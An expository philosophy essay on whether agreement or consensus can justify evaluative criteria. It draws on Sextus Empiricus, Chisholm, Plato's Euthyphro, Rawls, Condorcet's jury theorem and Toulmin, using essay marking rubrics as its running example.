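# Can Consensus Justify Evaluative Criteria?

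## Evaluative criteria and the regress in justifying them

Evaluative criteria are the properties by which people judge things of the same kind as better or worse, such as sharpness in knives, clarity in essays and accuracy in weather forecasts. Every evaluation relies on such a property, so anyone who disputes an evaluation can ask why that property should count. A common answer, in philosophy and in professional life, is that the relevant community agrees on it, or would agree after open discussion. Critics reply that one can still ask what the agreement has to do with quality. This dispute occurs in argumentation theory, ethics and epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief). It stems from the old problem that the reasons people give for a criterion seem to need criteria of their own.

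Evaluation is judging the value, merit, worth or significance of things. Sune Holm Pedersen (2019), in *Foundations of Evaluative Criteria in Rhetorical Criticism*, takes this definition from the evaluation theorist Thomas Schwandt and applies it to the criticism of speeches. A threshold is the level on a criterion at which something counts as good enough. Two examiners may share clarity as a criterion for essays and still disagree about how clear a passing essay has to be. A threshold needs a defence as much as a criterion does, because whoever set it could have set it elsewhere.

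Critics cannot do without criteria, though they often leave them unstated. Pedersen collects remarks making this point from half a century of writing on speeches, beginning with Herbert Wichelns's 1925 essay, which founded the modern discipline.

### Where criteria come from and what makes them appropriate

Pedersen distinguishes the problem of origin, which is where a critic gets criteria, from the problem of appropriateness, which is what makes those criteria right for the thing judged. People easily mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second, and his history of the field includes a good example. In 1947 the speech scholars Baird and Thonssen advised critics who needed standards to use Aristotle's, use those of some group of rhetoricians and logicians, or rely on the "united wisdom" of their colleagues. For the last option, they described a procedure in which a panel of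 experts listens to many speakers, sorts them into five classes from superior to poor, and records in statistical detail what the superior performances are like.

A critic who follows this advice gets usable criteria, and Pedersen grants that their pedigree lends them some credence. But if someone asked why the criteria suit the speech at hand, the critic could only answer that other people use them. Edwin Black, a later critic, had made much the same complaint about appeals to Aristotle. He argued that a genius's endorsement is a reason to consider an idea seriously but doesn't show that the idea is right.

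Wichelns had already argued that a criterion can be wrong for its object. Literary critics look for permanence and beauty, but on the usual reading of his essay, a speech should be judged by its persuasive effect. William Norwood Brigance made the point more fiercely in 1933. He thought it close to grotesque to test a statesman's speech in a crisis for permanence, because the statesman has no time to polish sentences for posterity. Critics could still score such speeches for permanence, and their scores might be perfectly consistent, but that consistency wouldn't show that permanence was a suitable criterion.

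Here, a criterion is called sound if it is the right one for the thing being judged. Soundness is distinct from acceptance, even if some kind of acceptance turns out to be what makes a criterion sound. Pedersen's solution is to derive criteria from what a thing is for, though he concedes that the difficulty then becomes how to establish what it is for.

Barnet Baskerville, another critic of speeches, explained in 1953 why the problem of appropriateness has no final answer. He wrote that we can never know for certain which standards are best, because "that too is a judgment, based upon other standards", and those standards rest on further assumptions. He found this discouraging but true, and called selecting and validating criteria the most vexing part of the critic's work.

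### The regress argument

For example, a student gets 58 for an essay when the pass mark is 60, and asks why. Her teacher points to the rubric, which awards marks for a clear thesis, use of evidence and orderly structure. The student asks why those count and originality does not. The teacher answers that the examiners' board adopted the rubric.

That answer fully explains where the rubric came from. It may also establish the rubric's legitimacy, meaning its authority to bind people whether or not it is sound, because the board has the power to set the rubric and the student's mark stands. She can grant all this and still ask why the board's view is a reason to think the rubric tells good essays from bad. Suppose the teacher says that the board's members have read thousands of essays. This reason relies on experience as a criterion for judging examiners, but long experience can also harden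 a prejudice. If the teacher adds that experienced examiners give marks that predict success at university, predictive success becomes the criterion. It needs a defence too, since a rubric that rewarded expensive schooling might predict success just as well.

Each criterion in the chain is used to judge something different. The rubric is for judging essays, experience for examiners, and prediction for ways of choosing examiners. Improving the rubric therefore does nothing to end the chain, because after the first step the student is doubting something the rubric does not apply to.

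In general form the argument runs as follows.

1. An evaluation is justified only if its criterion is justified.
2. A criterion is justified only by a reason that shows it to be sound.
3. Judging that reason to be a good one takes a further criterion.
4. The further criterion needs the same support as the first.
5. An endless chain of criteria, a circle of criteria, or a stop for which nobody gives an argument justifies nothing.

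Therefore, no evaluation is justified.

The first four premises produce the regress of criteria, but the conclusion also requires premise 5, because someone could accept that behind every criterion there is another without finding this a problem. Philosophers have disputed premise 5 by questioning whether a chain of criteria has to end, and premise 2 by questioning whether every criterion needs a reason behind it.

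Premise 3 has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, anyone who judges a reason to be good uses some criterion, perhaps without noticing. On the strong reading, the person must also be able to state and defend that criterion before the reason can support a judgment. The weak reading is hard to deny, but premise 4 seems to need the strong one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* reports an argument by Kevin McCain and William Rowley that people can employ a method of reasoning without any beliefs about the method, just as a driver who never exceeds fifty miles an hour keeps to a speed limit of fifty even if she has never heard of it. An experienced examiner might, then, judge reasons well by a criterion she has never put into words. That may reassure the examiner, but it is little use to a student who wants to know whether she does judge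 well. The regress therefore has most force when someone has challenged an evaluation and is owed an answer.

### The sceptics' three bad endings

Premise 5 comes from ancient Greek scepticism. The fullest surviving source is Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century CE. It sets out five "modes", patterns of argument that lead to suspension of judgement. Diogenes Laertius credits them to a certain Agrippa. Two of the modes draw on disagreement and on the way appearances vary with the observer. The other three concern attempts to settle a disagreement by giving reasons, and together are known as the Agrippan trilemma.

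The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains why a chain of grounds can take exactly three forms. The chain either goes on forever or ends. If it ends, it ends either in the claim it began with or in another claim for which nobody has offered a ground.

According to Sextus Empiricus, an endless chain of justifications does not help because it gives us no starting point. A circular justification fails because whatever should confirm the claim must itself be confirmed by that claim. An examiners' board would be reasoning in a circle if it judged its rubric good because expert examiners endorse it, and judged those examiners expert because they mark according to the rubric.

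He gives most attention to the unargued stop, which he calls hypothesis, and raises several objections to it. If one person may assume something without argument, others have an equal right to assume the opposite. One board could postulate that a good essay defends a clear thesis, and another that a good essay explores a question and leaves it open. Assuming something true without proving it also makes it look suspect, while assuming something false makes whatever rests on it unreliable. His sharpest objection, which comes last, is that if assuming something could establish it, one might as well assume the very point in dispute. The teacher could have postulated the 58 without mentioning a rubric. Anyone who wants to stop the chain at a particular place therefore has to explain why that place is better than the beginning.

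Scholars disagree about whether Sextus himself held premise 5. Jonathan Barnes, whose treatment of the five modes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the best, reads him as condemning all three forms of argument as bad. The encyclopedia's entry objects that such a verdict would be a doctrine, and Sextus claimed to hold none. Gisela Striker reads him as turning his opponents' own standards against them. Sextus compared the sceptic's phrases to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with what they expel.

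The numbered argument has no such protection. Its conclusion covers every evaluation, including the judgement that the argument is a good one, so anyone who asserts the conclusion because of the premises relies on a judgement that is unjustified if the conclusion is true. The argument still poses a problem for people who reject its conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Cling points out that a closely related problem arises even if no sceptic presses it, because opponents of scepticism hold several commitments that look plausible individually but are inconsistent together. Likewise, people who believe that some evaluations are justified, and who find each of the five premises plausible, have to give up that belief or at least one of the premises.

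### Chisholm's problem of the criterion

In *The Problem of the Criterion*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982) introduces the problem with a pile of apples. To sort the good apples from the bad, we need a way of recognising the good ones, and we can do this by look, feel and taste. It is less clear how to recognise good beliefs. We want a method for sorting them from bad ones, but methods can also be good or bad, so we need a method for choosing methods, and this leads to an infinite regress.

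Chisholm notes that in practice people trust observation, logic and the procedures of science, and if pressed they say that these procedures produce good beliefs. But to check this, they must already be able to tell good beliefs from bad. Chisholm divides the difficulty into two questions: (A) what do we know, and (B) how are we to decide whether we know? The sceptic holds that we cannot answer A until we have answered B, or B until we have answered A, and so cannot answer either.

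There are two ways to begin regardless. Methodists, as Chisholm calls them, start from an answer to B. John Locke started from the criterion that credible beliefs derive from sense experience, and David Hume used the same criterion to argue that whole books should be burned. Particularists start from an answer to A. G. E. Moore would hold up a hand, say he knew it was a hand, and reject any theory that implied he did not know this.

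Both starting points have counterparts in evaluation. Michael DePaul poses the problem for ethics by asking which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. When marking essays, a methodist examiner begins with a rubric and accepts whatever marks it yields. A particularist examiner picks a few essays she is sure are excellent and drafts a rubric to fit them. Baird and Thonssen's panel of listeners followed the particularist approach, since the experts ranked the speakers first and then drew the criteria from those rankings.

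Chisholm sided with the particularists. He objected that methodism starts from a sweeping generalisation without any reason for adopting it, and that Hume's version rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. He held that one can know that this is a hand without applying any test. He admitted that every answer to the problem, including the sceptic's, begs the question against the others. Robert Amico objected that this left no independent reason to be a particularist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm replied that the problem has no solution, but that particularism at least allows progress.

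Particularism is probably harder to defend in evaluation, because the particularist has fewer undisputed cases to start from. Hardly anyone in Moore's audience doubted that he had a hand, but two competent examiners can disagree about whether the same essay is any good.

Chisholm's circle is different from the regress, though the two are easily confused. Montaigne, whom Chisholm cites for the problem, describes both in a single passage, first as a wheel and then as a retreat to infinity. The regress adds a new criterion at every step. The circle has only two members, particular judgements and the criteria for making them, and each seems to need the other first. They therefore need different remedies. Knowing either member independently of the other would break the circle, so a handful of essays known to be good would be enough. A particularist who relies on such essays is in effect denying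 premise 1, since on this view some evaluations are justified before anyone has a criterion. Someone pressing the regress will still ask what justifies those evaluations. If the particularist gives a reason, the regress starts again, and if not, the particularist has stopped without an argument.

### Agreement as a place to stop

Solving both problems requires a starting point that other people have no equal right to reject. A bare assumption doesn't qualify, since anyone may assume the opposite. Agreement looks more promising, because when everyone concerned accepts a criterion, none of them assumes the opposite.

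The sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that even unanimous agreement doesn't settle whether a view is true. A school's theory was unknown before its founder was born, although its followers now think it sound, and the opposite of what everyone accepts today may likewise be sound but undiscovered. Sextus still followed the laws and customs around him as a guide to action, without claiming that they were true. A sceptic could similarly mark essays by the board's rubric for a whole career without claiming that its criteria were correct. Agreement must therefore do more than guide practice if it is to answer the regress.

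Modern epistemologists have mostly doubted that consensus can justify a criterion. Chisholm accepted Cardinal Mercier's condition that no external authority can be the ultimate criterion, because one can direct the same doubts at the authority. He counted it a merit of his own account that it made no appeal to "the scientists of our culture circle". Krister Talvinen (2009), in *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, remarks that scepticism would survive a majority vote against it. But these views concern knowledge of the world, where there are plainly facts for a majority to be wrong about. It is less obvious that there are such facts about what makes an essay or a speech good. Baskerville worried instead that agreement among critics was virtually impossible to get, because so many conflicting criteria were in circulation.

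The proposal to be tested is that justification can nevertheless acceptably stop at agreement. On this view, if the people concerned accept a criterion, or would accept it after open discussion, the criterion is justified and they owe no further reason for it.

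## What agreement could do for a criterion

Whether agreement can justify a criterion depends on who has agreed and what their agreement is supposed to achieve. For example, "The board agreed on this rubric" and "any sensible person would agree on this rubric" are different claims, and people make them for different purposes.

An actual consensus is agreement that a group has reached. The group may be everyone the criterion affects, which for an essay rubric includes pupils, teachers and the universities that rely on the marks, or only the experts, in this case the examiners. People also describe the result of a formal procedure, such as a vote of the examiners' board, as agreed, though a vote of seven to five leaves five members who think the rubric is wrong. Standards bodies also accept a consensus that falls short of unanimity. An idealised consensus is the agreement people would reach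 under stated ideal conditions of discussion, such as full information and unlimited time, even if the discussion never takes place.

Agreement could do four jobs for a criterion. In its constitutive role, agreement is what makes the criterion sound. If a family invents a word game and agrees that rare letters score highest, a word full of rare letters is a better word in that game, and the family can't be wrong about that. In its evidential role, agreement is a sign that the criterion is sound on other grounds. Suppose that bakers who trained in different countries all judge dough by how far it stretches before it tears. Their agreement suggests that stretch matters to bread, but stretch would matter even if no baker had noticed.

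Agreement could also give a criterion legitimacy. When the members of a housing cooperative vote to allocate flats by time on the waiting list, a member who wanted to allocate them by need still has to accept the result. Or agreement could simply let people coordinate on one criterion, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the road.

When people need to coordinate, agreement has a small constitutive role. In the driving example, keeping left is right in Britain because everyone else keeps left. But agreement only settles the choice between two sides that would serve equally well. It doesn't make safety the point of having a rule, and a rule that let drivers use whichever side they liked would be bad even if they all agreed on it.

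### Authority and coordination

David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as the moral power of one agent to require or forbid actions by others through commands. He warns against the expert/boss fallacy, the inference that someone who knows best what should be done therefore has authority over everyone else. A patient has good reason to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund's reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Likewise, a consensus of examiners might be excellent evidence that a rubric is sound without giving them the right to impose it. The rubric might get its authority from a vote of everyone affected, even if that vote is poor evidence of its soundness.

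Joseph Raz ties authority more closely to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out his view that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Expertise therefore counts towards legitimacy. To the charge that this confuses knowledge with authority, Raz replies that the charge shows only that knowledge is not enough for authority, and leaves open whether authority requires it.

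Idealised consensus has particular difficulty establishing legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Simmons's argument that hypothetical consent may help to justify an institution morally, but that only actual consent can make it legitimate. A pupil who would have agreed to a rubric under ideal conditions can still object that she never did agree to it. But requiring actual consent is also a problem, because people rarely give it. Few pupils have ever consented to a rubric, and David Hume pointed out that almost every state began in violence.

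To coordinate, people need only a measure that all of them can use. John Rawls (1999) relies on agreement in this way in *A Theory of Justice*. He proposes comparing how well off people are by their share of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, because reasonable people could accept that measure in public but could not agree on how to measure happiness. He does not claim that primary goods are all that makes a life go well.

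A shared criterion can also keep a group's preferences coherent. Suppose a board is choosing among rubrics A, B and C. From best to worst, one third of the members rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever rubric the board adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, discovered this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

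Zenker, van Laar and colleagues (2023), in *Norms of Public Argumentation and the Ideals of Correctness and Participation*, point out that such cycles disappear if discussion first leads the group to agree on a single criterion. This holds only if the members also place the options in the same order on that criterion and differ only about where on the scale they would like to be. If everyone accepts that A gives the least weight to structure, B more and C the most, a member who wants as much weight on structure as possible will not prefer A to B. That rules out the preferences of the last third, which removes the cycle. The board can now reach a stable decision, even if structure were a poor criterion for judging essays.

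### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, which the Perseus Digital Library publishes in English, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant. Euthyphro is confident that the prosecution is holy, and defines the holy as what is dear to the gods. Socrates gets him to admit that the gods quarrel, and that their quarrels must concern right and wrong, since they could settle disputes about numbers by arithmetic and disputes about weights by weighing. The same act might then please Zeus and displease Cronus, which would make it both holy and unholy. Euthyphro then redefines the holy as what all the gods love.

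Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first answer, and Socrates argues that this refutes the definition. A thing is beloved because someone loves it, just as it is carried because someone carries it. If being holy and being loved by all the gods were the same property, then saying that the gods love a thing because it is holy would mean that they love it because they love it. Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holiness without explaining what holiness is.

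The argument depends on which answer Euthyphro chose. He could have said instead that an act is holy because all the gods love it. The gods could not then love it for its holiness, since it would have none until they loved it. Similarly, if clarity is a sound criterion because examiners agree on it, they cannot have agreed on it because it was sound. They may have had some other reason, such as that clear essays are quicker to mark.

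A record of past agreements would not show whether agreement makes criteria sound or only identifies the sound ones, because infallible judges and judges whose approval made criteria sound would both approve all the sound criteria and no others. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask what would have followed if the judges had agreed on something else. If the family had agreed that common letters score highest, common letters would have made for better words, but if the bakers had agreed to judge dough by the colour of the bowl, their criterion would still have been unsound.

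Zenker and colleagues find both roles in modern theories of public debate. Moderate proceduralists treat a sound discussion procedure as a sign that its outcome is correct. Radical proceduralists hold that the participants' agreement, after an impeccable discussion, partly or entirely constitutes the outcome's correctness. Looking to procedure is appealing partly because people seldom have uncontroversial criteria for judging the outcome directly. But a good procedure may be reliable only because the participants are tacitly applying criteria of another kind. If so, even an agreement that never went wrong would only be evidence that the outcome is correct.

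### Three kinds of procedure

Rawls distinguishes three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result. His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. If the fair division is the equal one, the group can let one person cut the cake and take the last piece. The standard for the right result is independent of this procedure and prior to it, and the procedure is sure to meet it, because the cutter gets the largest possible slice by cutting equally. A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. It also has a prior standard, that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no rules of evidence guarantee that result, even when the court follows all of them.

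In pure procedural justice there is no prior standard. Rawls's example is gambling. If people bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero, then any resulting distribution of the money is fair because it came about through a series of fair bets.

Having one person cut a cake and another choose first works because the cutter wants a large slice and can see how big the slices are. Choosing criteria is seldom like this. A board could imitate the procedure by having teachers write the rubric without knowing whose pupils they will use it on. This would discourage favouritism, but an impartial teacher can still overrate neat paragraphs.

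The trial is a better comparison when a criterion serves a purpose outside the procedure. If the rubric is meant to identify pupils who are ready for university, a board can deliberate properly, agree unanimously and still adopt a rubric that fails to identify them. Likewise, Brigance's complaint about judging speeches by their permanence would stand even if every critic favoured permanence.

The family's word game is closer to gambling, and so are many thresholds, within limits. Rawls says that a pure procedure settles what is just only if the outcome stays within a certain range. A pass mark of 20 might let through pupils who cannot write a paragraph, and one of 95 might fail nearly everyone. But 55 and 60 may be equally good, and then 60 is the right pass mark because the board properly decided on it. Agreement might therefore make a threshold on a criterion the right one, even if it is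 only evidence for the criterion itself.

Estlund argues against stretching the gambling model too far. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, he asks, why not replace elections with a coin toss? A coin toss is cheaper, and it gives everyone the same chance of changing the outcome, which is zero. He infers that people want a vote partly because they expect voters' views to be at least a little better than chance. A board that chose between clarity and originality by coin toss would also be fair to both camps, but its members would probably find the idea absurd, which suggests that they think there is something to get right. Someone who believes in the constitutive role can correctly reply that a coin toss is not an agreement, but this reply concedes that fairness alone does not make a criterion sound.

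Rawls's account also matters for idealised consensus, because he insists that a pure procedure makes an outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility does not show that a distribution is fair. The parallel with idealised consensus is imperfect, because ideal discussion might lead everyone to the same criterion, whereas fair bets can produce almost any distribution.

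Even so, a merely imagined discussion cannot justify anything by having taken place, because it never did. Estlund makes this point about the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as Estlund reads him, counts political decisions as legitimate when ideal deliberation could have produced them. Whether a decision passes that test does not depend on the procedure that actually produced it, so Estlund concludes that the test is a substantive standard, even though its definition mentions a procedure. Anyone who says that idealised consensus makes criteria sound should therefore treat actual agreement as at best evidence of what people would agree on under ideal conditions.

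### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, who discovered the voting paradox, also gave the evidential role its mathematics in 1785. Suppose a board has to vote on whether its rubric should reward originality, and suppose there is a correct answer. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) states his two main assumptions plainly. The voters decide independently, each examining the evidence alone, and each is more likely than not to choose correctly. In its simplest version the theorem also assumes that there are only two options and that all voters have the same probability p of being right. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

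P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up correct.

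By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 11 people is right about 25% of the time, and one among 101 people about 2%. Condorcet himself warned that larger assemblies of unenlightened voters are more prone to error. A large majority in favor of a criterion is therefore no reassurance if most of the voters share a prejudice.

Independence matters as much as competence. If everyone copies one voter who is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many people vote. Partial copying is almost as harmful. Suppose one member of the board is an opinion leader, and each of the others copies the leader's vote half the time and otherwise judges independently, with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 62% of the time on a board of 11, and this falls to about 60% on a board of 101.

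People who vote in secret may still not be independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because the same things may have influenced them all. Examiners who trained with the same handbook will tend to make the same mistakes wherever the handbook is wrong. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. If the handbook has an 80% chance of pointing its readers towards the right answer and a 20% chance of pointing them away from it, the majority's chance of being right approaches 80%, rather than certainty, as the group grows.

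So how strongly a consensus of experts supports a criterion depends less on how many of them agree than on how they came to agree. If one examiner values clarity because it reveals muddled thinking and another because readers have little time, their agreement is probably better evidence than that of two examiners who learned the same maxim from the same teacher. Discussion gives each expert more information and more perspectives, which may make her more competent, but it also makes the experts' reasons more alike.

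The theorem also assumes that one option is correct independently of the group, its discussion and its vote, and that a voter is right if she votes for that option. This assumption bears directly on Plato's question. If the vote itself made the criterion sound, the majority would be right every time, whether three people voted or a hundred and one, and saying that a voter was right 60% of the time would only mean that she was in the majority that often. People who cite the number of experts behind a criterion as evidence for it must therefore accept that the experts could have been wrong.

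The correct answer may still depend on agreement of some other kind. Constructivists, who think that moral facts are products of human thought or practice, can use the theorem as long as those facts were constructed before the vote. When lexicographers vote on how to spell a word, earlier usage has already made one spelling correct, and the vote is evidence of that usage. Critics who deny that questions about values have correct answers will say that the theorem does not apply to criteria.

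Someone who accepts that questions about originality have correct answers still needs a reason to think that examiners get them right more than half the time. Forecasters can check their predictions against the next day's weather, but checking examiners' judgments in the same way would require already knowing which criteria are sound, which leads back to Chisholm's circle.

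## Toulmin: standards that belong to a field of inquiry

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1922–2009) denied that a single set of standards applies to all arguments, because lawyers, geologists and mathematicians have different problems to solve. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he described what their arguments have in common and where they differ. In *Human Understanding* (1972) he tried to explain how a discipline can change its standards for good reasons. His work seems to make a field's established practice the natural place for justification to stop. Most of what he wrote suggests that people in a field can agree on an unsound standard, although some readers take him to mean that whatever they agree on is sound. He never fully explained what makes a standard sound if agreement does not.

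### Pushing an argument back to its backing

Toulmin modelled argument on the law court rather than on mathematical proof. Someone makes a claim, someone else challenges it, and different challenges call for different kinds of answer. His best-known example is the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. Hitchcock (2002) retells this example as a dialogue in *Toulmin's Warrants*.

The challenger asks what the speaker has to go on, and the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin calls this fact the data. The challenger may accept it and still ask what it has to do with Harry's nationality. The speaker answers with a warrant, a general statement that licenses this kind of step. Here the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the warrant holds only generally, the speaker can conclude only that Harry is presumably a British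 subject. "Presumably" is the qualifier, which marks how strongly the data support the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant doesn't apply, for example if Harry has become an American citizen. The challenger may also ask why anyone should accept the warrant. The speaker then gives its backing, here the law on nationality in British colonies.

If the challenger then asks why the law should decide the matter, the speaker can do little more than explain that nationality is a legal status, which people acquire in whatever way the law provides. The challenger is now asking for a justification of the field's practice, and someone who rejects that practice altogether is no longer arguing about Harry's nationality.

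The teacher's defence of the 58 has the same parts. Her claim is that the essay falls short of a pass, and her data are that it never settles on a thesis. Her warrant, which contains the evaluative criterion, is that an essay without a clear thesis generally deserves a low mark. A rebuttal would be that the task called for an open-ended exploration. The backing for the warrant might be the examiners' experience of what readers can follow, or simply the board's decision.

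Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Toulmin, list statutes, systems of classification and census statistics among the things that can back a warrant. A statute makes it correct that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If Parliament had legislated otherwise, Harry's birth there would not have made him one. But if the warrant is that people from a certain town are generally Catholic, the backing is a census, and no decision by the census office could make the warrant correct. Agreement can therefore make a warrant correct in one argument and at most be evidence for it in another, although both arguments fit Toulmin's model equally well. James Freeman, whose proposal Hitchcock and Verheij summarise, sorts warrants by how people establish that they are reliable. He distinguishes institutional warrants from empirical ones, and puts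 evaluative warrants in a separate class.

Toulmin thought people could use some warrants without first backing them. Pineau's (2013) master's thesis, *Toulmin's Field-dependency Thesis and the Threat of Relativism*, quotes Toulmin's remark that if we challenged every warrant on sight, "argument could scarcely begin". Without some accepted warrants, nobody could tell which facts bear on which claims. So anyone who argues has to take some warrants for granted, at least provisionally, but this doesn't show which ones. Freeman complains that Toulmin never explains what entitles people to rely on the warrants they leave unchallenged. Sextus would have added that others are equally entitled to assume the opposite ones.

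### The force of "cannot" and the criteria for using it

People say that a prime number greater than two cannot be even, that a person cannot lift a two-ton rock unaided, and that a witness cannot repeat hearsay. Each time, the speaker is telling others to rule something out. Toulmin calls this practical implication the force of "cannot", and it is the same in every field. The grounds for ruling something out, which he calls the criteria for using the word, vary by field. In these examples, they are the definition of a prime, the limits of human muscle, and the rules of evidence.

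*Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism* (Bermejo-Luque, 2004) quotes the general pattern Toulmin found behind such uses. Given what P is, people must rule out anything that involves Q, because doing otherwise would be R and invite S. For the witness, P is the law of evidence, Q is repeating what somebody else said, R is a breach of procedure, and S is a rebuke from the judge. For the prime number, R is a contradiction.

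Bermejo-Luque points out that "good" also has both force and criteria. Its force is to commend, whether we are talking about a knife or an essay, but the criteria differ, perhaps sharpness for the knife and clarity for the essay. This explains how two examiners with different criteria can still disagree about whether an essay is good. If "good essay" simply meant "clear essay" to one and "original essay" to the other, each could accept everything the other said.

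Field-dependence is Toulmin's thesis that the standards for judging arguments differ from one field of inquiry to another. *On Toulmin's Fields and Wittgenstein's Later Views on Logic* (Godden, 2002) distinguishes what varies between fields from what stays the same. The basic layout of data, warrant and claim stays the same, as does the force of words like "cannot". The data, the warrants, their backing and the criteria for using such words all vary. Nobody disputes that a historian and a chemist need different evidence, but the variation in warrants and backing is controversial because they determine what counts as a good reason.

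Toulmin mainly criticized logicians who judge all reasoning by the standard of mathematical proof and so find other arguments deficient. He thought they were faulting these arguments for failing a standard they were never meant to meet. Brigance's complaint about judging speeches by their permanence was similar. Standards can also differ within one field. In a late essay, *Reasoning in Theory and Practice*, Toulmin gives the example of O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in a criminal court but still had to pay a great deal of money to the dependants of the people he was accused of killing. Civil courts require less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require.

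Critics have sometimes read more into the thesis than it contains. In 1961 Raziel Abelson objected that it would leave lay people unable to tell good reasoning from bad in any field they had not mastered. Pineau replies that fields can share warrants and that outsiders can learn the relevant ones. Someone with no training in pharmacology can see what is wrong with testing a drug only on ninety-year-old men and then recommending it to everyone.

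### How a discipline changes its standards

*Human Understanding* concerns disciplines, such as physics or law, whose members share aims. The members of a science aim for a certain kind of explanation, and their problems are the things they want to explain but cannot yet. They propose new concepts to deal with these problems and keep the ones that do so best. Toulmin compared this process to evolution by natural selection, in which a population varies and some variants survive.

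The standards for selecting concepts change too. In his late essay, Toulmin recalls that Leibniz rejected Newton's theory of gravitation partly because it provided no mechanical connection between the Sun and the Earth. Physicists of the time commonly treated such a connection as a criterion of a good explanation. Physicists today do not, understandably, since a theory that lacked it predicted the motions of the planets extremely well. On this account, physicists learned from experience that the criterion was a poor one, rather than merely coming to prefer another.

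This idea of learning is central to Toulmin's conception of rationality. Lukešová, in *Evoluční epistemologie Stephena Toulmina*, quotes his claim at the opening of *Human Understanding* that people show their rationality by being ready to recognise and overcome the faults of their earlier procedures, not by arranging their beliefs in a neat formal system. Holzbachová explains that Toulmin also distinguished impartiality from timeless truth, two senses of objectivity that philosophers had treated as one. For example, a judge can be impartial while applying laws that a later parliament will amend.

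Toulmin therefore rejected both absolutism, the view that one fixed set of standards holds for every time and field, and relativism, the view that each community's standards are final for that community. Hitchcock and Verheij report Bermejo-Luque's observation that Toulmin blamed relativism on the mistaken belief that being rational means conforming to a deductive system. Someone who believes this and finds many systems in use may conclude that nobody can judge between them. Toulmin made a similar objection to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, who he thought exaggerated the differences between rival schools of scientists and overlooked the continuity in their methods. If each school really were cut off from the others, its leading figures could set the standards and nobody outside would have grounds to object.

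Toulmin planned to say more about what makes a choice of concepts right. Critical Rationalism's *A note on Stephen Toulmin as a critic of Kuhn* (2017) mentions a third part of *Human Understanding*, on "The Rational Adequacy and Appraisal of Concepts", which he seems never to have published.

### Agreement or experience

Toulmin gives agreement its largest role where nothing fundamental is in dispute. Pineau describes his distinction between clear cases, where the members of a discipline share ideals of explanation that determine how to judge a new concept, and cloudy cases, where the ideals themselves are in dispute. Toulmin thinks there is still something for the members to get right in a cloudy case, and he tells them to compare rival strategies "in the light of historical experience and precedents". If agreement made standards sound, there would be nothing to get right, because the members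 would have no sound standard until they agreed again.

The philosopher Harvey Siegel objects that this leaves people with only their own judgement, so those with rival ideals will simply follow their inclinations. He is partly right. A physicist who prizes mechanical explanation may draw a different lesson from Newton's success than one who prizes exact prediction. But she can't draw any lesson she likes, because if every mechanical model of gravity fails to fit the planets' orbits, her programme has failed by her own standards too. Experience can therefore narrow the choice without always settling it, much as precedents do for a judge.

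In *Reasoning in Theory and Practice*, Toulmin says that the "most reflective and best informed people" in an area refine its standards. If their agreement were enough to make a standard sound, it wouldn't matter how well informed they were. He adds that what the ancient Greek mathematician Theaetetus considered rigorous would not have satisfied Carl Friedrich Gauss in the nineteenth century, and that our successors will go beyond our ideas too. He concludes that we should be modest about our present standards, which would make little sense if acceptance alone made a standard sound.

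Toulmin says much less about how to tell refinement from change. Calling some people the best informed requires a criterion for judging them, as did the teacher's appeal to experienced examiners. Toulmin also stresses the role of accident, and thinks twentieth-century physics would have developed differently if Einstein's imagination had been less visual. If a discipline's standards depend that much on chance, their survival isn't conclusive evidence that they are the right ones.

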